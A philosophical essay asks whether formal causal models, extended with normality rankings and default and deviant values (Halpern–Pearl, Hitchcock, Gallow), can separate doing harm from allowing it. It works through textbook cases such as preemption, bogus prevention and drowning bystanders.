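# Normality, defaults and actual causation as a way to tell doing harm from allowing it

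## Doing, allowing and causal models

In moral philosophy, doing harm means bringing it about, and allowing harm means failing to prevent it when one could have. Someone who pushes a non-swimmer into deep water does harm, while someone who stays on the bank when they could pull out a person already drowning allows it. Both victims die, and both would have lived if the other person had acted differently, yet people commonly judge the push to be worse. Philosophers have argued for more than half a century about what separates the two cases and whether the difference matters morally.

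More recent work on causation bears on that argument. Philosophers and computer scientists have built formal models of what caused what in a particular case, and some of these models now include information about what is normal, meaning what usually happens or what ought to happen. This information may explain why people say that striking a match caused the flame but don't mention the oxygen, which was just as necessary. It might also explain why they say that the pusher killed and the bystander only let die.

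### The moral claim

The modern debate goes back to Philippa Foot, who asked in 1967 whether there is a moral difference between "what one does or causes and what one merely allows". She answered that there is. Fischer, in *The Indispensability Argument for the Doing/Allowing Asymmetry*, summarizes her view as the claim that, other things equal, doing harm is harder to justify than allowing the same harm. Philosophers call this the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing. "Harder to justify" means that doing the harm is permissible only for a greater good or some other stronger reason.

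Woollard (2012), in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, illustrates the point with a mountain rescue worker who is driving two badly injured men to hospital when she sees a third man in the path of a rolling boulder. If she stops to save him, the other two will die. It seems that she may drive on. Now suppose the boulder is blocking her road, and she can reach the hospital in time only by pushing it towards the third man. One man would again die and two would live, but it seems that she may not push it. Saving two lives justifies letting the third man die but not crushing him. Woollard thinks that anyone who gives up the doctrine must drastically revise ordinary morality, either by allowing people to kill to protect their personal projects or by requiring them to make constant sacrifices to save strangers' lives.

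Consequentialists reject the doctrine because they hold that whether an act is right depends only on consequences, not on the intrinsic nature of the act (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Consequentialism*). The two boulder cases have the same consequences, so on this view they must get the same verdict. Muñoz (2020), in *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, traces the appeal of this reasoning to the idea that to act is just to produce an outcome. Some consequentialists try to keep the distinction by counting a killing as bad in itself, in addition to the death. Muñoz objects that they thereby abandon the idea of action that made consequentialism compelling.

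One need not be a consequentialist to doubt that doing harm is in itself worse than allowing it. In *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, Rachels (1975) described two men who each stand to inherit if a six-year-old cousin dies. Smith drowns the child in the bath. Jones walks in planning to do the same, but sees the child slip, hit his head and fall face down in the water. He watches him drown, ready to push his head back under if necessary. Rachels found Jones's behaviour no less reprehensible than Smith's and concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die.

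Warren Quinn, a defender of the doctrine, thought that such pairs do not refute it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* sets out his reply, which uses an analogy with privacy. The police need less justification than an ordinary citizen to enter a home without permission, yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, morally worse. How much justification an act needs is therefore a separate question from how bad the act is without any. Smith and Jones have no justification at all, so they can be equally wicked even if the doctrine is true. Quinn's reply seems right, but it only removes an objection and gives no reason to accept the doctrine.

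The same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry separates doing and allowing from several contrasts that people easily mistake for it:

- Action and inaction: an actor can spoil a performance by failing to turn up, and a donor can let a child starve by phoning to cancel a payment, although philosophers disagree about how to classify such cases.
- Intending and foreseeing: a driver who hits one person to avoid killing a larger number kills without intending the death, while someone may let a child drown precisely in order to inherit his fortune.
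- Blameworthy and blameless: killing in self-defence can be acceptable, and letting one's own children starve is appalling.

### Why "causing" does not separate the cases

An obvious proposal is that a person who does harm causes it and a person who allows harm does not. Rachels considered a medical version, in which a doctor who gives a cancer patient a lethal injection causes the death, but if the doctor merely stops treatment, the cancer causes it.

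Whether the proposal works depends on what causing is, and the simplest theory comes from the courts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, the dominant test of factual causation in English and American criminal and tort law asks whether the victim would have suffered the harm but for the defendant's action. If not, the harm has but-for dependence on that action. The non-swimmer would not have drowned if the pusher had not pushed, and the drowning person would have lived if the bystander had reached down, so both the push and the failure to rescue are causes under this test.

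Rewording the test does not obviously help. Shelly Kagan considered asking whether the harm would have occurred if the agent had not reacted as he did, and applied this to someone who watches Maude drown. If that person had not refused to save her, she would have survived. The reworded test therefore fails to separate doing harm from allowing it, because the agent's reaction in standard cases of allowing harm makes as much difference to the outcome as a push does in a case of doing harm.

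A defender of the proposal could reply that an omission (not performing an action that was open to the agent) never causes anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) cites several philosophers who hold this view, including David Armstrong, who holds that only positive factors drive what happens in nature. But if omissions cause nothing and people are morally responsible only for what they cause, a parent who never feeds a baby is not responsible for its death, which almost nobody will accept. The defender can avoid this result by distinguishing a wide sense of "cause", which covers the parent and the bystander, from a narrow sense, which covers only those who do harm. The defender must then explain the narrow sense without simply restating the distinction between doing and allowing.

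Legal practice suggests that the missing element might be what is expected of a person. Courts usually impose no liability for failing to prevent a harm, even when the harm would not have occurred but for the failure. They make exceptions for people with a particular status, such as parents, for those who undertook to help, and for defendants who caused the peril themselves. A drowning may depend in exactly the same way on the inaction of a stranger and of a lifeguard on the same bank, but the law can still treat the two differently because it expects different things of them.

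### Variables, equations and contexts

Calculating but-for dependence in a model helps show exactly what it captures and what it leaves out. Halpern and Hitchcock (2018), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, introduce the standard kind of model with the example of a forest fire. The model has three variables, each with the value 1 or 0. L is 1 if lightning strikes, M is 1 if an arsonist drops a lit match, and FF is 1 if there is a forest fire. The choice of variables limits what the model can express. For example, it has no variable for unattended campfires, so we cannot use it to conclude that a campfire started the fire.

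A structural equation is a rule that fixes the value of one variable given the values of others. If either source of fire is enough, the equation is

FF = max(L, M),

since the larger of the two values is 1 whenever at least one of them is. If the wood is so wet that it takes both sources to get a fire going, the equation is

FF = min(L, M),

since the smaller value is 1 only when both are. Halpern and Hitchcock call these the disjunctive and the conjunctive model.

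| Lightning (L) | Match (M) | Fire if either is enough | Fire if both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both equations take the dryness of the wood, the undergrowth and the oxygen as given, so they hold for the forest as it actually was that day. They don't imply that lightning, with or without a match, always starts fires.

Halpern and Hitchcock use one further variable, U, to determine whether the lightning strikes and the match drops. Its value is a pair (i, j), where i fixes L and j fixes M. U is exogenous because factors outside the model determine its value. L, M and FF are endogenous because the equations determine theirs. An assignment of values to the exogenous variables is called a context. In the context (1, 1), lightning strikes, the arsonist drops the match, and there is a fire in both models. As long as no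 variable influences itself through other variables, a context fixes the value of every variable in the model. These values can be worked out in order, starting with the variables that depend only on the context.

The equality sign in a structural equation works like an assignment in a computer program. FF = max(L, M) is an instruction to look up L and M and set FF to the larger value. Ordinary algebra would also let us infer constraints on L and M from the value of FF, but the structural equation does not set either of them. If the forest catches fire in some other way, that does not make lightning strike. Some authors write ":=" instead of "=" as a reminder. This one-way reading matches how people ordinarily reason about what would have happened. On a calm day with no arsonist about, there would have been a fire if lightning had struck, but it is not true that lightning would have struck,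 or a match would have dropped, if there had been a fire.

### Overriding an equation

An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, whatever its own equation would have given. Formally, one replaces the variable's equation with the chosen value and leaves every other equation as it was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses the example of a gas grill. The gas is on high and someone has pressed the igniter, so the flame is high and the meat comes out well done. Suppose that something sets the flame to low regardless of the gas and the igniter. The flame's own equation no longer applies, but the equation that links the flame to the meat still does, so the meat comes out rare. The gas stays on high, because changing a variable affects only the variables that depend on it. Any independent process that overrides the usual causes counts as an intervention,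 whether or not a person is involved.

We can now compute but-for dependence. In the context where lightning strikes and the arsonist drops the match, we intervene to set M to 0. In the conjunctive model there is then no fire, since min(1, 0) = 0, so the fire has but-for dependence on the match. In the disjunctive model the fire still occurs, since max(1, 0) = 1, and it also occurs if we remove the lightning and keep the match. So neither the lightning nor the match passes the but-for test in this model, although together they plainly account for the fire. This well-known defect of the test is the main reason philosophers and computer scientists have looked for better definitions of actual causation, the relation between one particular event and another that it caused.

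Halpern and Hitchcock argue that defining causation with models that already contain causal information is not circular, because the equations describe only what would happen under various interventions. Two people can agree on every equation and every value and still disagree about what caused a fire.

### What the equations leave out

The drownings are as easy to model as the fire. For the push, let P be 1 if the agent pushes, S be 1 if the victim cannot swim, and D be 1 if the victim drowns, with D = min(P, S). For the failure to rescue, let W be 1 if the victim is in deep water and unable to get out, and N be 1 if the bystander does not pull him out, with D = min(W, N). In each case both inputs are 1 and the victim drowns, but setting the agent's variable to 0 saves him. Apart from the letters, the two models are identical to each other and to the model of the wet forest. The information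 that N stands for an omission and P for a push is in the English descriptions of the variables, not in the equations.

With variables this coarse, any rule that uses only equations and values must treat the pusher and the bystander alike. Halpern and Hitchcock propose adding a ranking of possible worlds from more to less normal, so that two cases with the same equations can still differ. They deliberately leave open which considerations should shape the ranking. Hardly anyone pushes strangers into rivers, and nobody should, so the push is abnormal by both statistical and moral standards. But these standards may conflict over the bystander. If few people at a riverbank stop to help and all of them ought to, failing to rescue is statistically normal but morally abnormal. Philosophers already disagree in this way about smaller matters, such as whether a neighbour who fails to water some flowers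 causes them to die.

There may be no settled standard for machines. In later work described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Woollard argues that how the distinction between doing and allowing harm applies to people who design and use machines depends partly on norms and conventions that do not yet exist. Can adding information about what is normal to a causal model distinguish doing from allowing, and if so, who should supply that information?

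## The Halpern–Pearl definition and the cases it cannot tell apart

When lightning and a dropped match would each have been enough to burn the forest, neither is a cause of the fire under the but-for test. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition to handle such cases in 2001 and revised it in 2005, under the title *Causes and Explanations*. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) describes this HP definition as the most influential of its kind, judging by citations. Halpern and Pearl look for but-for dependence in altered circumstances as well as in the actual ones. If nobody had dropped a match, for example, the fire would have depended on the lightning. The main difficulty is deciding which alterations to permit.

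### The three clauses

The definition applies to a causal model in a particular context. The candidate cause is the fact that a variable X (or a group of variables) has a certain value x. The outcome can be any statement about the values of variables, such as FF = 1. X = x is an actual cause of the outcome if it meets three conditions:

- AC1: X = x and the outcome both really occur.
- AC2: The endogenous variables divide into two groups, Z (which includes X) and W, and there is some other value x′ for X and some setting w for the variables in W, such that (a) the outcome fails if interventions set X to x′ and W to w, and (b) the outcome still occurs if X has its actual value x, even if interventions set any of the variables in W to their values in w and hold any of the variables in Z at their actual values.
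- AC3: No smaller part of X = x meets AC1 and AC2.

AC1 excludes events that never happened. AC3 excludes causes with irrelevant parts. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that without AC3, if dropping a match caused the fire, then dropping the match and sneezing would also count as a cause.

AC2 is the main condition. Its part (a) applies the but-for test under a contingency, the setting w. In the forest example, if lightning is the candidate cause and W contains only the match, set to 0, then without lightning there is no fire, since max(0, 0) = 0. Part (b) also holds, because with lightning there is a fire whether or not anyone drops the match. So the lightning is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the match. If W is empty, part (a) is the ordinary but-for test, so any single event that passes that test is also a cause under the HP definition.

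Part (b) is needed because part (a) alone would count too many things as causes. Halpern (2008), *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, explains part (b)'s present wording with a case due to Mark Hopkins and Pearl. A prisoner will die if B fires a gun that A has loaded, or if C fires a gun that C has loaded himself. In fact A loads B's gun, B does not fire, and C shoots the prisoner dead. Intuitively, A's loading the gun did not cause this death. Yet if B had shot and C had not, the death would have depended on what A did. The 2001 version of the definition tested part (b) only with all the changes to W made together, so it counted A's act as a cause. The 2005 version also tests each subset of those changes. If we stop C from shooting but leave B as he was, the prisoner lives even though A loaded the gun, so A's act no longer counts as a cause.

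### A poisoning with a backup

Preemption occurs when one potential cause produces an outcome that another would otherwise have produced. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) still treats it as the canonical example of a cause that fails the but-for test. Halpern and Hitchcock illustrate it with an assassin who poisons a victim's drink while a backup assassin stands ready to do it if the first does not. The victim drinks and dies.

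Let A be 1 if the first assassin poisons the drink, R be 1 if the backup is ready, B be 1 if the backup poisons the drink, and D be 1 if the victim dies. The context sets A and R to 1, and the equations are

B = (1 − A) × R

D = max(A, B).

So B = (1 − 1) × 1 = 0 and D = max(1, 0) = 1. The table shows the results of various interventions.

| Situation | A | R | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
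| First assassin refrains | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First assassin refrains, backup held to not poisoning | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First assassin refrains, backup not ready | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the first assassin refrains, but the backup steps in and the victim dies anyway, so the but-for test fails. Under the HP definition, we can put R and B in W and hold them at their actual values, 1 and 0. In the third row, D = 0 when A = 0, so part (a) of AC2 holds. Part (b) holds because the victim dies whenever A = 1, whatever the backup does. The first assassin's act is therefore a cause of the death.

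Now take the backup's readiness, R = 1, as the candidate cause. As long as the first assassin poisons the drink, the victim dies whether or not the backup is ready, so we have to set A to 0. The death then seems to depend on R: the victim lives if R = 0 (the fourth row), but if R = 1 the backup acts and the victim dies (the second row). But part (b) also lets us hold B at its actual value of 0, and then the victim lives even though the backup is ready. This is the third row, which we also used to show that the first assassin's act was a cause. The backup's readiness was not a cause, because she could have caused the death only by poisoning the drink, which she didn't do.

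This is an advance for analysing doing harm in terms of causation. The first assassin clearly killed the victim, and a theory that implied otherwise because someone else was waiting would be useless for this purpose.

### The 2015 version

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern 2015) replaces AC2 with a much simpler condition. We may set the candidate cause, X, to a different value and hold any other variables fixed, but only at their actual values. AC2 is satisfied if the outcome fails to occur under some such test. Part (b) is no longer needed, because returning X to its actual value returns every other variable to its actual value too, and the outcome occurs.

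In the poisoning case, if we hold B at 0 and set A to 0, the victim lives, so the first assassin's act is a cause. The backup's readiness, R, is not a cause, because when we test it we can no longer stop the first assassin from acting, and his poison kills the victim whatever R is.

The 2015 version gives a different result for the forest fire. If the match stays at its actual value of 1, removing the lightning does not prevent the fire, and removing the match does not prevent it if the lightning stays at 1. Neither is therefore a cause on its own, but the two together are, and Halpern calls each of them "part of a cause". He observes that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to such parts.

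Halpern's pollution example applies this to wrongdoers. Company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If 50 kilograms were enough to kill them, the two companies are jointly the cause. If it took 80 kilograms, A alone is the cause and B is not even part of the cause, although Halpern notes that B would typically count as a contributor in law.

Rosenberg and Glymour give a harder case in *Actual Causality*, their review of Halpern's 2016 book of the same name. A gang leader orders an obedient henchman to join him in a murder, and both shoot the victim. Either shot alone would have been fatal, and the henchman shoots if and only if the leader does. Under the 2015 version, only the leader's shot is a cause. If the leader had not fired, the henchman would not have fired either, and the victim would have lived. If the henchman had not fired, the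 leader's shot would still have killed the victim. Rosenberg and Glymour call this a "morally intolerable result", though they accept the same reasoning for a machine in which one stuck component makes another fail. The 2005 version does count the henchman's shot as a cause, because it permits the contingency in which the leader does not fire.

I think their objection rules out equating doing harm with being a cause in the 2015 sense, because someone who shoots a person dead has clearly done harm.

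### An antidote to no poison

Both versions also have trouble with a case that Halpern and Hitchcock call bogus prevention. An assassin plans to put lethal poison in a victim's coffee but changes his mind. A bodyguard, unaware of this, adds an antidote that would have neutralised the poison. The victim drinks the coffee and survives. Halpern and Hitchcock expect most people to say that the antidote didn't cause the victim to survive, since there was no poison for it to neutralise.

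Let H be 1 if the assassin holds back, G be 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote, and V be 1 if the victim survives. Either one is enough for survival, so

V = max(H, G),

and all three variables are actually 1. This is the forest fire again, with H for the lightning, G for the match and V for the fire. Under the 2005 version, the match was a cause because the fire depended on it in the contingency without lightning. The antidote is a cause for exactly the same reason: if the assassin had used the poison, the victim's survival would have depended on the antidote.

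The 2015 version does not give both of the verdicts that people want, which are that the match is a cause of the fire and that the antidote is not a cause of the victim's survival. With the assassin's restraint held at its actual value, the victim survives with or without the antidote, so the antidote alone is not a cause, which Halpern reports as a success. But the antidote and the assassin's restraint together are a cause, so the antidote is part of a cause, just as the match is part of a cause of the fire. The match and the antidote are therefore both causes if parts of causes are what people ordinarily call causes, and neither is a cause if only complete causes count.

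Revising AC2 could not change this. The two cases have the same equations and actual values and differ only in the names of their variables, so a rule that uses only this information and ignores what the names stand for must return the same answer for both. Halpern drew this conclusion in 2008 about every definition that depends on the structural equations alone, and Halpern and Hitchcock call it the problem of isomorphism. Isomorphic cases have the same equations and values, but people give different causal verdicts about them.

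One obvious solution is to add a ranking of worlds by how normal they are. Another is to say the model is too crude and add a variable for whether the antidote actually neutralised any poison. Both add information that these three variables and their equation do not contain.

### Two bodyguards who fake a rescue

The isomorphism in the second pair of cases is less obvious, because the equations match only after some relabelling. Two bodyguards want to look as if they have foiled a poisoning. The first puts an antidote in the victim's drink. The second waits until the antidote is in and then adds poison, but would not have done so if something had stopped the first. The victim drinks the harmless mixture and lives.

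Halpern and Hitchcock think that most people, "although by no means all", deny that the antidote caused the victim to survive. The antidote itself had set off the only threat to the victim's life.

Let G be 1 if the first bodyguard adds the antidote, P be 1 if the second adds the poison, and V be 1 if the victim survives. The equations are P = G and V = max(G, 1 − P). To describe the second bodyguard by what he withholds, let Q be 1 if he keeps the poison out of the drink, so that Q = 1 − P. If we also take the backup assassin's readiness for granted in the earlier story, the equations for the two cases have exactly the same form.

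| Poisoning with a backup | Faked rescue | Actual value |
|---|---|---|
| A: first assassin adds poison | G: first bodyguard adds antidote | 1 |
| B: backup adds poison | Q: second bodyguard withholds poison | 0 |
| D: victim dies | V: victim survives | 1 |
| B = 1 − A | Q = 1 − G | |
| D = max(A, B) | V = max(G, Q) | |

The first assassin's act was a cause because the death depended on it once we held B at 0. If we hold Q at 0 in the same way, so that the second bodyguard adds the poison regardless, the victim's survival depends on the antidote, which makes the antidote a cause. The 2015 version also counts the antidote as a cause, not merely part of one, because it always allows us to hold a variable at its actual value, and Q's actual value is 0. Halpern concedes that no variant of the HP definition handles the case without appealing to normality.

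Going back to the but-for test would give the desired answer about the antidote, since the victim lives with or without it. But that test would also fail to count the first assassin's act as a cause.

### Swapping 0 and 1

The relabelling that produced this match turned an act into an omission. P = 1 stands for adding poison and Q = 1 for not adding it, and the table pairs Q with B, which stands for a backup assassin's act. Likewise, in bogus prevention, the assassin's restraint takes the place of a lightning strike. The equations allow both pairings.

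That is because the HP definition refers only to a variable's actual value and some other value it could have had, not to 0 or 1 in particular. The earlier model of the drowning used N = 1 for the bystander's failure to rescue, with D = min(W, N). We could instead let C be 1 if he pulls the person out, with D = min(W, 1 − C), and the actual value of C would be 0. Either way, the test is whether the person would have drowned if the bystander had done the other thing. We could just as easily recode the pusher's variable so that 1 means he doesn't push. A modeller could adopt the convention that 0 always means an omission, but the HP definition would make no use of it.

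Omissions raise a further problem, because people also distinguish among them. Halpern's 2008 paper describes a hospital with 100 doctors. Billy has a mild illness, and the doctor assigned to him forgets to give him his medicine. Any of the other 99 could have given it, but none does, so Billy is still ill the next day. If the model has a variable for each doctor's treatment, each of the 100 failures to treat Billy is a but-for cause of his illness the next day, and every version of the HP definition counts it as a cause. Adding variables for who was assigned to Billy doesn't change this result, because the medicine works whoever gives it.

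One can avoid the result by leaving the other doctors out of the model. Halpern mentions this option but notes that someone who is also studying other patients may need variables for those doctors. It would be odd if the 99 doctors became causes of Billy's illness just because a researcher was studying other patients too.

An account of doing and allowing built on causal models must therefore distinguish the pusher from the bystander. It may also need to distinguish the lifeguard, or the assigned doctor, from everyone else who could have helped.

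### Newer formalisms

Restating the definition in another logic does not by itself help tell the cases apart. *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (2025) proves that Halpern's notion of actual cause has an equivalent formulation without interventions, which therefore gives the same verdicts on the antidotes.

Beckers (2025) departs further from the Halpern–Pearl definition in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*. He defines an event as a cause if the outcome depends on it in some suitably simplified version of the model, with certain causal links removed. The equations and the actual values determine the simplifications, so isomorphic cases still get the same verdict. Beckers may not regard this as a failure, because he starts from how people use causal claims to learn and communicate a causal model, and deliberately avoids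 relying on intuitions about examples.

Liu and Belle (2025), in *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus*, object that structural equations fail to distinguish actions from effects. They use a logic in which actions are basic, and start from the sequence of actions that agents actually carried out. Roughly, the cause is the shortest opening part of that sequence such that the outcome holds from then on and would not have come about if that part were deleted. If a robot picks up one object and then another, both actions together cause it to be holding at least one object, which parallels the 2015 verdict on the forest fire. Liu and Belle admit that this may seem wrong, since the first action had already achieved the result. They also admit that their account handles preemption poorly.

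Their approach treats acts and omissions differently, because someone who does nothing adds nothing to the sequence. But whoever lists the possible actions decides whether "wait" is one of them. If it is not, a parent who never feeds a baby cannot be a cause of its death. The simple view that omissions cause nothing failed because it had the same result. The account also gives no direct answer about the bodyguards, because it requires the outcome to be false at the start, and the victims are alive throughout.

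Holger Andreas and Mario Günther have gone furthest towards adding the missing information. Beckers (2026) compares the seven definitions of actual causation they have published in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*. Several of the earlier definitions used structure alone to separate preemption from cases in which an act merely switches the route to an outcome. The three most recent do so by labelling one value of each variable as the default and the other as deviant. Unless there is information to the contrary, the value that stands for an event is more deviant than the value that stands for an omission. Beckers objects that these later definitions give wrong results in preemption cases where the backup is not deviant.

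## Default and deviant values of variables

One way to tell isomorphic cases apart is to label each variable's values as default or deviant. A variable has its default value when nothing special happens, and any other value is deviant. These labels apply to one variable at a time, unlike a ranking of whole worlds. Hall (2007), in *Structural Equations and Causation*, considers the lack of this distinction the most philosophically interesting problem for structural-equations accounts of causation. The labels can distinguish the pusher from the bystander, but only if we choose the right defaults, and philosophers identify defaults in different ways.

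### Leaving a system alone

For Hall, the default is what an object or system does if nothing acts on it. An unlit match stays unlit until someone strikes it, so being unlit is its default state and burning is a deviation.

Tim Maudlin, in *Causation, Counterfactuals, and the Third Factor* (2004), uses the laws of nature to identify default behaviour. Newton's laws tell us how a body moves when no force acts on it, and how forces change that motion. Suppose that forces work only over tiny distances, and that a particle at rest starts to move after just one other particle has come near it. Maudlin thinks we know what set it moving, even if we don't know whether something else would have moved it otherwise. Peter Menzies, in papers published from 2004 onwards, also starts from the undisturbed course of a system, but he lets the context determine which system is relevant.

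Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, defines a variable's default value as the one we would expect if we had no information about intervening causes. It typically represents a state that sustains itself. He adds, as rules of thumb, that temporary events and human actions requiring voluntary bodily motion tend to be deviant, while whatever is compatible with keeping still tends to be a default. The default can also depend on the initial state. A living person will normally stay alive, but in a model of the raising of Lazarus, the default is that he stays dead.

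Gallow (2022), in *How to Trace a Causal Process*, suggests identifying defaults by asking what we imagine when we suppose that something was not so. If we suppose that a chef did not poison the president's food, we picture him preparing an ordinary meal, not shooting the president, so the ordinary meal is more of a default than the poisoned one. If we suppose that he did not prepare an ordinary meal, we picture him standing about doing nothing, which is more of a default still. But if we suppose that a man who is just standing about was not doing so, nothing in particular comes to mind, which is a sign that standing about is a default.

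### Hitchcock's self-contained networks

Suppose an assassin poisons a victim's coffee, a bodyguard who has an antidote does not use it, and the victim dies. The death depends, in the but-for sense, on both the poisoning and the bodyguard's omission. Yet "the assassin poisoned the coffee and the victim died" is a satisfactory story on its own, while "the bodyguard withheld an antidote and the victim died" makes sense only once we learn about the poison. Hitchcock turns this difference into a formal test.

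Call the variables in Z's equation the parents of Z. The causal network from X to Y consists of X, Y and every variable on a path of influence from one to the other. This network, N, is self-contained if every variable Z in it that has parents in N meets the following condition:

Z takes a default value when its parents in N all take default values and its other parents keep their actual values.

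In other words, nothing deviant happens in the network unless something else in the network is deviant.

Let A be 1 if the assassin poisons the coffee, G be 1 if the bodyguard gives the antidote, and D be 1 if the victim dies. The equation is D = min(A, 1 − G), and the actual values are A = 1, G = 0 and D = 1. The default value of each variable is 0.

- **The poisoning passes.** The network from A to D contains only those two variables. Set A to its default, 0, and leave G at its actual value, 0. Then D = min(0, 1) = 0, which is a default.
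- **The omission fails.** The network from G to D contains only G and D. G is already at its default, 0, and A keeps its actual value, 1. Then D = min(1, 1) = 1, which is deviant.

Hitchcock proposes that in a self-contained network, one event causes another if and only if the second would not have occurred but for the first. The poisoning is therefore a cause of the death. The death also depends on the bodyguard's omission, but the network connecting them is not self-contained, and Hitchcock calls this parasitic dependence. He does not say whether parasitic dependence is genuine causation. He claims only that people are strongly inclined to call the poisoning a cause and disagree about whether the omission is one.

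| | Self-contained network | Network not self-contained |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome depends on candidate | Cause | Parasitic dependence |
| Outcome does not depend on candidate | Not a cause | Another definition has to decide |

Defaults distinguish the two drownings in the same way. The equations were D = min(P, S) for the push and D = min(W, N) for the failure to rescue, and all the variables were 1. Not pushing, P = 0, is the default, and it leaves the non-swimmer alive. Not rescuing is also the default, but it is coded as N = 1, and with the other person already in deep water, he dies. So the push is a cause, and the second death depends only parasitically on the bystander. Swapping 0 and 1 no longer matters, because not rescuing is the default whichever number stands for it.

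### The bodyguards again

Hitchcock's test also separates the two pairs of cases on which the HP definition failed. The table shows what happens when we set each candidate cause to its default value. None of the four outcomes is but-for dependent on its candidate cause.

| Case | Candidate at its default | Self-contained? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire, either source enough | No lightning, but the match still starts a fire | No | Left to another definition |
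| Antidote to no poison | No antidote, and the victim is still alive | Yes | Not a cause |
| Poisoning with a backup | First assassin refrains, so the backup acts | No | Left to another definition |
| Faked rescue | No antidote, so no poison, and the victim is alive | Yes | Not a cause |

For the two cases it leaves open, Hitchcock suggests using the 2005 HP definition or his own similar 2001 account. Both count the lightning and the first assassin's act as causes, but the faked rescue was a counterexample to the 2001 account.

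The test has a less welcome result when someone has poisoned the coffee and two bodyguards each add enough antidote to neutralise the poison. Taking away one dose leaves the victim alive, so the network is self-contained and survival does not depend on either dose. Neither bodyguard therefore counts as a cause of the victim's survival. Hitchcock admits that this may seem counterintuitive, and suggests adding variables for the state of the coffee after each dose, which makes only the first bodyguard to act a cause.

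The distinction between causation and parasitic dependence also differs from the distinction between acts and omissions. If the bodyguard gives the antidote and saves the victim, his survival depends on her act only parasitically, since without the antidote he would have died of the poison. Harmful outcomes can also depend on acts only parasitically. In an example of Gallow's, James steals jewels from a museum because Dalton disabled the alarm the night before. If Dalton had done nothing, the alarm would have sounded, which is deviant, so the network from Dalton's act to the theft is not self-contained. On Hitchcock's test, the theft therefore depends on Dalton's act only parasitically, just as the victim's death does on the bodyguard's keeping the antidote in her pocket.

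### Tracing a process from an omission

Gallow uses defaults differently. He begins with the candidate cause and traces its consequences through the model, one equation at a time. Each consequence is a contrast, such as the victim's dying rather than surviving. It is deviant if the alternative is more of a default than what actually happened, and otherwise it is a default consequence. His rules are roughly these:

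1. Work downstream, and decide whether to include a variable's parents before deciding about the variable itself.
2. Include a consequence only if it follows from all the included consequences for that variable's parents taken together. To check, switch those parents to their alternative values, leave every other value in the equation as it was, and see whether the result changes.
3. Include every deviant consequence that the other rules permit. Default consequences are optional.
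4. After including a default consequence, keep including everything that follows from it until the different strands come back together in a single consequence.

If we can trace a process from one event to another in this way, and the process has no unnecessary starting points, the first event is a cause of the second.

In the poisoning with a backup, the first assassin's act has two immediate consequences, the victim's death and the backup's inaction. The inaction is a default consequence, so we may leave it out. We then set A, the first assassin's act, to 0 in the equation D = max(A, B) and leave B at 0. D changes from 1 to 0, so the first assassin's act is a cause of the death.

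For the bodyguard's omission, we start with G = 0 rather than 1, meaning the antidote is withheld rather than given. This is a default consequence, because giving the antidote is not more of a default than withholding it. In D = min(A, 1 − G), switching G from 0 to 1 while A stays at 1 changes D from 1 to 0. We can therefore include the victim's dying rather than surviving in the process, and we must because it is deviant. Nothing else follows, so the process is complete and the omission is a cause of the death.

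Gallow's theory always counts something as a cause when there is but-for dependence, so it does not separate doing from allowing by denying that omissions are causes. It does distinguish between ways the harm came about. Gallow calls the assassin's process a productive process, which includes all and only the deviant consequences. The bodyguard's is a dependence process, which starts from a default. Dalton's runs from a deviant act, through the alarm staying silent, which is a default, to a deviant theft. Someone could use this detail, which Hitchcock's test does not supply, to treat Dalton differently from the bodyguard.

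### How far inertia goes

Physics works well for setting the defaults of moving bodies without anyone having to decide what is normal. In Newtonian physics, an object's default velocity is whatever velocity it had before. Hitchcock calls a variable whose default depends on its earlier value an inertial variable. A boulder rolling towards a man will keep rolling unless something slows it down. A driver who passes by leaves the boulder on its course, whereas one who pushes a stationary boulder towards the man changes its motion.

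The default is harder to identify for a hovering helicopter. Its velocity is constant, as it would be if no force acted on it, but it stays up only because its rotors keep pushing air downwards. If the system includes the running engine, it hovers when left alone. If we count the engine as something acting on the airframe, the airframe falls when left alone. Newton's laws describe both cases correctly and do not determine where to draw the boundary. Suppose also that the pilot has to keep moving the controls to hover. By Hitchcock's rule of thumb about bodily motion, letting go is the default. A pilot who deliberately lets go and kills the passengers would then be related to their deaths in the same way as the bystander is to the drowning, which is hard to accept.

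Hitchcock's criteria conflict in the case of holding one's breath. Holding one's breath requires no movement, so the rule about bodily motion suggests that it is a default. But breathing carries on by itself, while holding one's breath takes continued effort, so the criterion of self-sustaining states suggests that breathing is the default. Gallow's method also favours breathing, because when we imagine someone not holding her breath, we picture her breathing normally.

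A beating heart involves constant activity, so a default need not be an absence of events. Hitchcock discusses a similar case, in which poison kills a victim only because his digestive system carries it into his blood. He treats working digestion as the default because it continues on its own, but concedes that the right default can depend on the level of analysis. In everyday thinking a person stays alive unless something kills him, but a physiologist might regard death as the default, since staying alive takes so much work by delicate organs. Hitchcock considers letting only genuine laws of nature set the defaults, but doubts that the resulting theory would match ordinary intuitions.

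This choice affects whether the bystander counts as a cause in the full sense. A person already drowning is alive, and people ordinarily treat staying alive as the default. But if the default is whatever happens when the system is left undisturbed, the default for a non-swimmer in deep water is to drown. Not rescuing him then leads from one default to another, so the network is self-contained. Since the death depends on the bystander's omission, the bystander is a cause in the full sense under Hitchcock's principle, just like the pusher.

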